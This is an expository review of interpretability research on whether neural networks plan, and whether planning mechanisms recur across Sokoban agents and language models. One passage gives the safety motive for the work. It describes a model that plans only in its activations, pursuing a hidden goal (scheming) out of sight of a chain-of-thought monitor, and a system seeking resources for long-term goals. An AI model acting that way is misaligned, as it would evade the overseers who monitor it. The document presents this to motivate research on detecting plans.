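# Comparing many neural networks to find shared planning mechanisms

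## What is the proposal to look for one planning mechanism in many networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. The result is a program that nobody wrote and that can't be understood by glancing at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that program by finding out what the parts of a trained network compute and how they work together. One question in the field is whether networks plan, meaning that they form an internal record of a later step and that this record shapes what they do now. Researchers have found such records in networks that play Sokoban or chess, solve mazes, or write rhymes, mostly by studying one network at a time. The proposal is to compare many networks to learn whether these separate findings are instances of one mechanism and, if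 so, what makes it appear.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards through trial and error, and its designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game's rules. The researchers still found grids of numbers inside it that match the shape of the board, each tied to one direction. A strong activation on a square of a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right, perhaps many moves later. The researchers call these grids path channels, and anyone who knows which direction each grid represents can use them to read much of the network's route before the first push.

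That finding could be specific to one network, to networks of that design, or to Sokoban, or it could describe how trained networks plan in general. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one Sokoban network by hand, then ran an automatic version of the analysis on four more of the same design that differed only in their random starting point. They found similar path channels in each, but warn that a network of another design might have learned a different algorithm.

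### What is inside a network

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so a plan for one puzzle or sentence would have to be represented in the activations.

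Network architectures differ in how their layers connect. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over an image or board and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its activations form a stack of grids called channels. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so the same weights are applied repeatedly. The Sokoban network, a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is both convolutional and recurrent. This version, DRC(3,3), runs three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence.

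Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. While the model produces a single token, information only moves forward through the layers.

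### Reading and changing activations

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave language models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a" because of the word that follows, a model needs something in its activations that depends on that word before it has produced it.

The easiest way to look for it is with a linear probe. The researcher records the activations at the word "is" for many such prompts and trains a simple classifier to predict the coming profession from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI-safety company Conjecture, gives the example of a probe that seems to detect king safety in a chess network but may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates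 with king safety.

Changing the activations and watching the output gives better evidence. In activation patching, researchers would run the model on a second prompt, about someone who studies living organisms, and copy an activation from that run into the run about financial records. If the output then changes from "an" to "a" (for "biologist"), the copied activation carried information that the choice of article depended on. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or rescales some of them, to push the behaviour in a predicted direction.

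Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the accountant-related components in cases where a model had picked the right article, and the models got worse at producing "an". They then multiplied the same kind of component by five in cases where a model had failed. Performance on the "an" prompts rose sharply, but multiplying randomly chosen components gave no such gain. Neither change had much effect on prompts that call for "a", which a model can get right by default because it is the more common article.

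Those components were not single neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To get cleaner units, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary models that stand in for the network's MLPs. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

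$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec},$$

where $f$ is an activation function and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ approximates what the MLP would have put out. Training pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero on any given input, and each entry, called a feature, should then respond to one concept. Accounting gets a feature of its own, or several.

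A circuit is the subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. We can draw one by joining the features with arrows, weighted by how much each feature directly raises the next. In the example, the words about financial records activate accounting features, which activate features that promote "an", which raise the probability of "an". The weights are exact only if we take the network's attention patterns as given, so the diagram leaves out how those patterns arose. A mechanism is a description of a circuit at a stated level of detail, covering the parts, the operations they perform and their causal organisation. Two networks with different circuits may still share a mechanism if the description is coarse enough, and much of the later argument is about how coarse it may be.

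Training starts from random weights, and this starting point is called the seed. Two networks trained from different seeds, with the same architecture, data and objective, usually end up with quite different weights.

### The three parts of the proposal

The proposal is to take an analysis that has found a plan representation in one network and repeat it on others, first with new seeds, then with other sizes, architectures and tasks. A plan representation is an internal state that encodes a future action or output and causally affects what the network does. Researchers would then identify what recurs, comparing both the representations and the operations that build and use them, since networks with the same representations might build or use them differently. Finally, they would try to relate the mechanism's presence or absence to how each network was built and trained.

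In Sokoban, this last part would involve checking whether weaker networks also have the path channels found in DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues report that DRC(3,3) solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. A smaller version with one layer and one step per move solves 28.1%, and a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrence, solves 59.4%. The ResNet plays fairly well without a loop, but its solve rate doesn't show whether it has path channels. The small DRC might lack them, or it might have them and extend them badly. These questions remain open because Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only DRC(3,3).

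Several lines of work share this aim, and each supplied a piece of it.

### Universality

The idea that separately trained networks end up alike inside is older than the work on planning. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The four scored almost identically, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether equal scores meant equal insides. They ran the networks on the same images and, for unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the same layer of another, computed the correlation of their activations $X_i$ and $Y_j$:

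$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \nu_j)]}{\sigma_i \tau_j},$$

with $\mu_i, \nu_j$ the means and $\sigma_i, \tau_j$ the standard deviations. Then they paired each unit with its best counterpart. In the first layer the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Many features recurred almost exactly, in other words, and some had no counterpart at all.

Li and colleagues also compared this loose pairing, in which two units may share a partner, with a strict one-to-one pairing. Some units that matched well under the loose rule matched poorly under the strict one. They suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. The Sokoban networks vary in a similar way, with between 28 and 36 planning channels in the four that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled automatically. Strict one-to-one matching of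 these channels would show a difference between the networks even if all four planned identically.

Olah and colleagues turned the observation into a hypothesis, which they named universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called it deliberately speculative. As evidence, they had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four image networks with different architectures. They described this evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were typical or exceptional.

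Olah and colleagues' more lasting contribution is a standard of proof. Correlation is not enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same pictures but detect different things. They ask researchers first to characterise several features carefully, then to show that those features form in many models, and finally to give evidence that the same weight structure connects them in each. When they wrote this, no one had met that standard for anything as complicated as a plan, and neither they nor Li and colleagues were studying planning.

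### Reasons to expect planning to recur

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives an argument for why planning in particular should be universal. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process need not list whole plans and score them. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops checks the calendar first, because time is the tight constraint, and settles the rest later. Someone in a maze can temporarily ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide.

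Training tends to find compact solutions, because a solution that constrains fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary and so occupies more of the parameter space. A system that faces varied problems also needs to be general. Together, these pressures favour a few general-purpose parts over many specialised ones. Search breaks problems into subproblems that are themselves search problems, so one procedure that accepts any target can be reused for each of them. If this argument is right, quite different training runs should converge on something like general-purpose search.

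Ivan Vendrov, commenting under johnswentworth's post, disputed two of the steps. He argued that gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) selects for small weights, which are not the same as a short description. He also argued that if most parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice performance collapses after about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related and that a factor of two already implies a great deal of freedom, but the two did not resolve the disagreement.

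Vendrov also points out, more usefully for comparing networks, that the recursive structure of search favours it only in recurrent architectures, where the same weights can act on one subproblem after another. *Searching for Search* argues that a transformer that evaluates candidates several times before producing a token would have to learn the evaluation separately in each layer that uses it, and that the number of layers limits how many steps it can take. So the convergence argument is strongest for networks like the DRC, which also provide the most detailed evidence. Path channels in a recurrent network are roughly what one would hope to find based on Wentworth's argument, but they provide little evidence about transformers.

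### From toy models to a call for comparison

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk about work in progress at the research organisation FAR AI, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described a way to test for learned goals by alternating between toy models and more realistic ones. Researchers build a toy model with a known reward inside it, check whether an interpretability probe can find that reward, try the probe on a more realistic model, and use the results to design a better toy. His first toy models had been very easy to interpret, and he had come to think they were unrealistic. His next target was a Sokoban network from a 2019 DeepMind paper. The network solved more levels when it got extra steps to process the board before moving. He took this as a sign that it used an iterative procedure to improve its actions, and guessed that it contained candidate plans along with evaluations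 of how good they were.

Garriga-Alonso's method depends on universality, although he did not propose surveying many networks. A probe tuned on a toy model is informative about a realistic model only if the two represent their goals in a similar way. Garriga-Alonso also worked on the path-channel analysis.

Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of one family of language models, Qwen-3, to isolate the effect of size, and they explicitly call for comparisons between families. Such comparisons are difficult, they say, because few comparably capable models have transcoders available. They are somewhat encouraged that circuits for multi-step factual reasoning look similar in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, and the far larger Claude. But that resemblance is on a different task and falls far short of the standard that Olah and colleagues set.

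### Why people want the answer

Much of the motive is safety. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. A model that planned only in its activations could in principle pursue a hidden goal, which researchers call scheming, without leaving any trace in the text. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they found that the ability grows with size and recommend monitoring it. Garriga-Alonso had the broader concern that a system with long-term goals has reason to seize resources whatever those goals are, and he wanted a way to tell whether a given model has such goals. For either purpose, a plan detector developed on one network has to work on others, which depends on whether they hold their plans in a similar form.

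The other motive is to save labour. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand, but once they knew what path channels looked like, an automatic procedure could find them in the retrained copies. A large language model has far more to inspect, and researchers have fewer tools for inspecting it. If mechanisms carry over, researchers can work one out in a small network and then know what to look for in a large one. Olah and colleagues imagined that, in the best case, researchers could catalogue features across models in a kind of periodic table. In the worst case, each model would need its own study, and the field would have to pick a few important models and hope that they did not change every year.

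### The piecemeal alternative

Sceptics think there may be no common mechanism to find. *Searching for Search* allows that a transformer might not search at all, but get by on a "giant bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that together look like foresight. Less sceptically, Hanna and Ameisen think that models do plan, but learn to do so task by task, depending on the model's capacity, how hard and common the task is, and how much it matters to the training objective. For instance, Qwen-3 14B uses an upcoming noun to choose the article before it, but seldom shapes a whole line of verse around the rhyme at its end.

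Even so, Hanna and Ameisen report a pattern in many of the successful circuits, in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust what comes before it. Article choice and longer-range planning might count as one mechanism at that level of description, but they are separate mechanisms when described feature by feature. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the level of description, which more data will not resolve. The rest is empirical, and a survey could investigate it by varying the task within a single network as well as the network on a single task. Retraining the Sokoban player from new seeds varies the network as little as possible and keeps the task the same.

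## When does a network count as planning?

Researchers need a test for whether a network plans before they can compare how two networks plan, and they don't agree on one. The loosest tests require only that a future output can be decoded from current activations. The strictest also require that the network evaluate its plans by their outcomes.

### Reading the future off the activations

Hanna and Ameisen trace the loosest use of "planning" through several earlier studies of language models. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues (2023) decoded tokens beyond the next one from a model's activations, but did not call this planning. Dong and colleagues (2025) did use the term in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They asked models to write stories, probed the activations on the prompt for information about the coming text, and took a successful probe as a sign of a plan.

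*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses an information measure for a similar purpose. It compresses the activations that precede an output into discrete codes, then estimates how much information those codes contain about later tokens. This information fell steadily with distance for text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high for a task that a model can solve by working backwards from the end. The researchers interpret the second result as planning for later positions.

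A future output can be predictable without being planned, which is a problem for all such measures. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the activations at "4" could learn to predict that "10" will come three outputs later, because the sequence leaves no other possibility. But the network only has to add two to the last number, so it doesn't need to represent 10 in advance. A network that prints the same token forever would pass the probe test even more easily.

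A network may represent a future output without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui probed Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at the end of the first line of a couplet. They could decode the coming rhyme in all three families, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. A survey that used only probes would have counted models in every family as planning.

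Another risk is that the probe does the computing itself. Researchers can test for this by training a second probe on the raw input. If the second probe does much worse, that helps show that the information comes from the network's own processing.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a language model has read $n$ tokens. It plans for a token or concept $t$ if it has a representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

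1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k > 1$, so at least one other token comes first.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that $t$ can properly follow.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may form an "Austin" state as soon as it reads "Texas", and ablating that state may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would satisfy the first condition. But predicting "is" doesn't require the capital's name, so the "Austin" state probably does nothing to produce "is". If "is" would have appeared without that state, the model has not planned backwards.

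In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the article depends on the planned noun. If an "accountant" state raises the probability of "an", it is changing the current step to fit a later one. Ablating that state should then affect both "an" and "accountant", whereas ablating the corresponding state in the Texas sentence should affect only the last word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the state might favour "an" by accident, because its vector happens to point roughly in the direction the model uses to output "an". When they changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through intermediate features. Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case writing "an" is just starting the word. They reply that models behave similarly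 in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is an unlikely unit. This seems a fair reply, although both examples involve looking only one word ahead.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages but defines them more loosely. Forward planning creates a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token, and backward planning uses it to generate the tokens in between. Planning counts as successful only if the representation causally contributes to the goal token and the intermediate tokens make that token more likely. If a model's plan changed the intermediate tokens without making the goal token more likely, the model would be planning backwards unsuccessfully, whereas under Hanna and Ameisen's definition it would not be planning, since the context would not license the goal.

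Maar and colleagues test whether the intermediate words prepare for the goal. They take the second line of a generated couplet, remove the first line and the final word, and ask the model to fill the gap. For example, they cut "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The prompt then has no earlier line to rhyme with. If the model still supplies a word with the right sound more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the wording of the line must make that sound more likely. This alone does not show that an internal plan produced the wording, so they also steer the model at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme and repeat the test on what it then writes.

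### Plans that the network evaluates

Research on game-playing agents has usually defined planning more strictly, requiring an agent that plans at decision time to have an explicit model of its environment. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, has such a model and runs a tree search over possible futures before it acts. The Sokoban-playing DRC has no explicit model, so under that definition it couldn't plan, whatever happened inside it.

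In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It doesn't matter how the agent makes those predictions.

Bush and colleagues test each condition in a separate step. They first guess which concepts an agent could usefully plan with and probe for them. In Sokoban, for example, a probe might decode which direction a box will next leave a given square. They then decode the plan repeatedly while the network is computing, and look for signs that it abandons or repairs a bad plan, such as a short route that turns out to be blocked. Finally, they alter the plan inside the network and check whether the agent's behaviour changes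 to match. They conclude that a DRC meets all three conditions.

Evaluation is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Bush and colleagues describe their evidence on how plans form as qualitative. A network whose plan improves over several internal steps might be predicting where each route leads, or it might be applying local rules that extend some paths and erase others without evaluating any whole route.

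The language-model definitions do not require evaluation. If the words "financial records" immediately activate an "accountant" state, and that state promotes "an", then the model is planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, even though it never compared "accountant" with an alternative such as "bookkeeper". This is not planning under the game definition, because the model evaluated nothing. An agent could meet the game definition without working back from a goal, by extending several routes forward from a box and keeping the one with the best predicted outcome.

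### Preparing for later tokens

A network can also prepare for later steps without settling on a particular output. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a transformer's activations contain information useful later. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now that only later tokens need, possibly at the expense of the current prediction. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help later.

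Pre-caching is possible because of how transformers learn. During training, a model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and each position has its own prediction error, or loss. Later positions can read the activations of earlier ones through attention, so a change at position $i$ can reduce the loss at a later position $j$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the shared weights $\theta$ that acts at position $i$, the gradient that updates the weights is

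$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the current prediction. The terms with $j>i$ encourage pre-caching by rewarding computation at one position that helps at a later one. Wu and colleagues remove these terms in what they call myopic training. A myopically trained model can still read its earlier activations, but it is never trained to prepare them for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

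They first tried this on an artificial task that should make pre-caching worthwhile. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat its input. When it is on, the model has to use the sines of the previous ten inputs. An efficient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, even though it is never needed there, and add up the stored values at later positions. A model that doesn't store these values has to compute ten sines at once.

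Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to store the sines. At $p = 0.3$ they reached a normalised loss of 0.003, while myopic models reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. At $p = 0.01$, about nine in ten stored values are never needed, yet the ordinary model's loss was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. A linear probe found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer's output. The probe could not have computed it from the input, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation.

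The gap was much smaller with real text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch in both ways. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40. A version that could not look at earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept nearly all the benefit of context even though it had no incentive to prepare for later tokens. They also trained a model to make only the current prediction, using the ordinary GPT-2's activations from earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current prediction to help with later ones. For GPT-2, breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what the activations reveal about later tokens.

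Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. These runs are harder to interpret because the team did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch. They started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, so the gap reflects how models adapt when the signal disappears. They also used passages of only 64 tokens.

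Multiplication gave clearer evidence of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate, apparently because it could use the extra positions for calculation, but made the myopic model substantially less accurate. They suggest that myopic training did not encourage the model to calculate on the padding, and that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the digits that mattered.

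Pre-caching can easily occur without planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and vice versa. A stored sine is clearly pre-caching, but it doesn't represent a future output or shape the outputs before it. The "accountant" state does both, but it also helps the model predict "an", which is its current task, so myopic training would reward it and Wu and colleagues would class it as a breadcrumb. A model with a small myopia gap may therefore still do a good deal of backward planning, and a large gap doesn't establish that a model does any.

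### Telling planning from improvisation

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for finding planning in individual stretches of text. In one example, a couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could produce the same next line, ending in "rabbit", in two ways. It may have chosen the word early and written towards it, or it may have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, which they call improvisation.

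Their units are the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that resemble transcoders but reconstruct their input activations. Let $y_n$ be the token the model is about to produce and $y_m$ a later one. A feature $f$ at layer $l$ and token position $t$ counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria.

The first is future-token encoding. Each feature has a direction $W_l[f]$ in activation space, which the model's output matrix can convert into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token $y_m$ must be among the top $K$. The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract $\alpha W_l[f]$, a scaled copy of the direction, from the activations at that layer and position and let the model continue writing. The next token $y_n$ and at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear from the text.

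Checking every feature this way would take far too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a passage of 100 tokens gives some 42 million combinations (the paper prints 4.2 million, apparently a slip). Nainani and colleagues narrow the search in stages:

1. They find the circuit for $y_n$, the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when they set all the others to zero. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
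2. They keep the features that encode some future token and group those that share a layer, a position and a target. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They subtract each group's combined direction at several strengths. If this meets the conditions for precursor influence and the new text is still coherent, the group is a candidate for planning.
4. For each surviving group, they work back through the earlier positions where it is active to find the first point at which the plan affects the output.
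5. They test the remaining features again at the moment when the model is about to produce $y_m$. A feature that influences $y_m$ only then gets the label "improvisation".

Features that encode no future token get the label "neither". Cases where steering produces nonsense, or where $y_m$ already appears in the prompt, get the label "can't say". In one coding task, suppressing features for the upcoming word "for" broke the program, as expected if the model was planning the word. But "for" was also in the prompt, so the features might have been tracking a word the model had already read.

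The procedure is causal and works on ordinary prompts, but it can miss plans. If a model has planned "rabbit" but would have begun the line with "His" anyway, the procedure can't detect the plan until the first word that the plan changes. The encoding criterion also assumes that a plan for a word appears as a high score for that exact token. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3's features for an upcoming Spanish noun respond to the English word, so a search for the Spanish token might miss them.

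### How the definition changes the count

Even the causal definitions for language models cover different cases. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' criteria exclude Hanna and Ameisen's main example. The criteria require a change in some token between the next one and the planned one, but if "accountant" is a single token, there is no token between "an" and "accountant".

Definitions also differ in how specific a plan must be. Maar and colleagues count a representation of a rhyme sound such as "-ight" as a plan, even though it leaves open the choice between "light" and "night", whereas Nainani and colleagues look for a particular token. A model that picks the sound at the start of a line and the word at the end could therefore be planning by the first standard but improvising by the second.

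These choices probably explain some of the conflict in published results. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal after testing 23 models, including members of the Qwen-3 and Gemma 2 families. Hanna and Ameisen saw little backward planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, and Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises the carrot couplet. The studies also used different methods and prompts, so the definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, but adding up the verdicts would not give a meaningful count of networks that plan.

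A survey would have to fix its definition of planning before looking at the results. Otherwise, researchers could choose a definition afterwards that made planning look common or rare. It would be safer still to record separately, for each network, whether a future output is decodable, whether the state that encodes it causes that output, whether the same state affects the steps leading up to it, and whether the network revises a plan that would fail to reach its goal. Anyone who preferred a stricter definition could then use the same data to recount how many networks plan.

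## When do two different networks have the same mechanism?

Whether two networks that both plan do so in the same way depends on what has to match. Two Sokoban networks might make the same moves, contain the same path channels, extend their paths by the same rules, or carry out those rules with corresponding weights. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Four kinds of sameness

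A toy path-finding task shows how they differ. The input is a picture of a player, a goal, and two corridors between them, one starting to the player's left and one to the right. The corridor lengths, $L$ and $R$, each range from one to nine squares and always differ, which allows 72 combinations. The network has to output the direction of the shorter corridor. For example, if $L=5$ and $R=3$, the correct output is "right".

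One network, the measurer, counts the squares in each corridor, stores $L$ and $R$ as two numbers, and picks the smaller. Another, the racer, extends a path down both corridors one square at a time and picks whichever path reaches the goal first. The two networks give the same answer in all 72 cases, so they have the same behaviour, but they don't represent the same information. In the example, the racer stops after three steps and never forms a state that encodes the 5.

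A memoriser counts and stores both lengths, perhaps because some other output needs them, but picks its direction from a memorised table of the 72 pictures. A linear probe could read $L$ and $R$ as easily from the memoriser as from the measurer, so the two networks represent the same information. But they use different algorithms, which a researcher could show by overwriting the stored 5 with a 2. The measurer would switch to "left", because 2 is less than 3, while the memoriser would still output "right". Ma and Rui's couplet study similarly found that several language models encoded a coming rhyme but did not use it.

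A fourth network stores the sum $L+R$ and the difference $L-R$, and outputs "right" when the difference is positive. In the example it stores 8 and 2. Together these numbers determine both corridor lengths, though neither is itself a length. To replace $L=5$ with $L=2$, a researcher would change the 8 to 5 and the 2 to $-1$, and the output would switch to "left", as it does in the measurer. Both networks obtain the two lengths and choose the smaller, so at that level of description they share an algorithm. Their implementations differ, because no part of one does the same job as a single part of the other. Two networks have the same implementation only if we can pair up their parts so that paired parts do the same job and the weights between parts are similar in both networks. This is close to the standard that Olah and colleagues set for saying that a circuit recurs.

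The four kinds are ordered from weakest to strongest, but only roughly, because networks that share information don't necessarily share behaviour. For example, a network could store both lengths and pick the longer one.

Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how finely we describe it. Two networks might both compare the lengths of two paths, but one counts outwards from the player and the other counts back from the goal. They share the algorithm "obtain both lengths and compare them", but not one that lists each counting step. Anyone who reports that two networks share a planning algorithm therefore has to say which description they share.

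### The same problem in philosophy and biology

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries them out. Two networks with the same behaviour match at the top level. Networks that represent the same information match partly at the middle level, and those that use the same algorithm match fully there. If we treat a network's units and weights as its hardware, networks with the same implementation match at the bottom level. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at Marr's middle level.

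Philosophers call a higher-level state or process multiply realisable if it can take several physical forms. Hilary Putnam argued in "Psychological Predicates" (1967) that pain is unlikely to be a particular brain state, because mammals, reptiles and molluscs can presumably all feel pain despite their very different nervous systems. Similarly, two networks with quite different weights might both plan by searching backwards from a goal, so a difference in weights does not by itself show that two networks plan differently.

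In "Multiple Realizability Revisited" (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that examples of multiple realizability often describe the mental state coarsely and the brain state finely. They argued that much of the apparent variety would disappear if we described both in the same detail. The same problem can arise when comparing networks, because a researcher could find "one mechanism, many implementations" almost anywhere by describing the mechanism vaguely enough.

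Biologists also ask why two structures are alike. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved single-lens eyes separately. In 1870 the zoologist Ray Lankester proposed the term "homoplasy" for likeness that does not come from a common ancestor. Here too, the answer can depend on how the structures are described. The wings of bats and birds are alike by descent as forelimbs, but they evolved separately as wings.

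Networks trained from different seeds have no common ancestor, so when they end up with the same mechanism, something about the task, data, architecture or training method must have favoured it. But two models fine-tuned from the same base model may share a mechanism only because both inherited it, in which case a survey should count them as one observation.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

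Overwriting the measurer's stored 5 was a small instance of a general test for causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm predict the effects of matching interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues define this relation formally by treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's variables are quantities such as "length of the left corridor".

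An alignment map connects the two. It assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own non-empty group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and may leave some network variables unused. It also specifies how to translate the activations in each group into a value of the algorithm's variable. Write $\tau$ for the whole translation, $i$ for an intervention on the network $\mathcal{N}$, and $\omega(i)$ for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention,

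$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take once the intervention is in place. Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, a type of activation patching. They take the activations aligned with one of the algorithm's variables from a run on a source input, patch them into a run on a base input, and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

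A task used by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, makes a good worked example. The network receives four items and has to report whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. One possible algorithm has three variables besides the inputs:

$$V_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad V_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Y = [V_1 = V_2].$$

Writing the items as letters, take A, A, B, C as the base input and D, E, F, F as the source.

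| Run | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base, with $V_1$ copied from the source | false | false | true |

The algorithm outputs "false" on both inputs but "true" after the swap. If the network's output also changes to "true" when we copy over the activations aligned with $V_1$, we can rule out crude explanations such as "the patch copied the source's answer".

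A different source input can distinguish this algorithm from a rival that behaves identically but stores only the first item, $x_1$, and works out everything else in one final step. If the source is D, D, E, F, then $V_1$ is true in both runs of the original algorithm, so swapping it changes nothing and the output stays "false". Under the rival algorithm, swapping $x_1$ turns the base input into D, A, B, C. Both pairs are now unequal, so the output becomes "true".

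Few networks match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report a score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For $N$ pairs of base input $b_k$ and source input $s_k$, with $Z$ the activations aligned with variable $V$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{N}\big(b_k;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s_k)\big) = \mathcal{A}\big(b_k;\, V \leftarrow V(s_k)\big)\Big].$$

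Finding $Z$ is the difficult part, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, as the sum-and-difference network does with its corridor lengths. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" but stores the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each stored number depends on both. Undoing the rotation separates the inputs. Distributed alignment search automates this by learning an orthogonal matrix, which in effect rotates the activations into new coordinates, and performing the swaps in those coordinates (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025).

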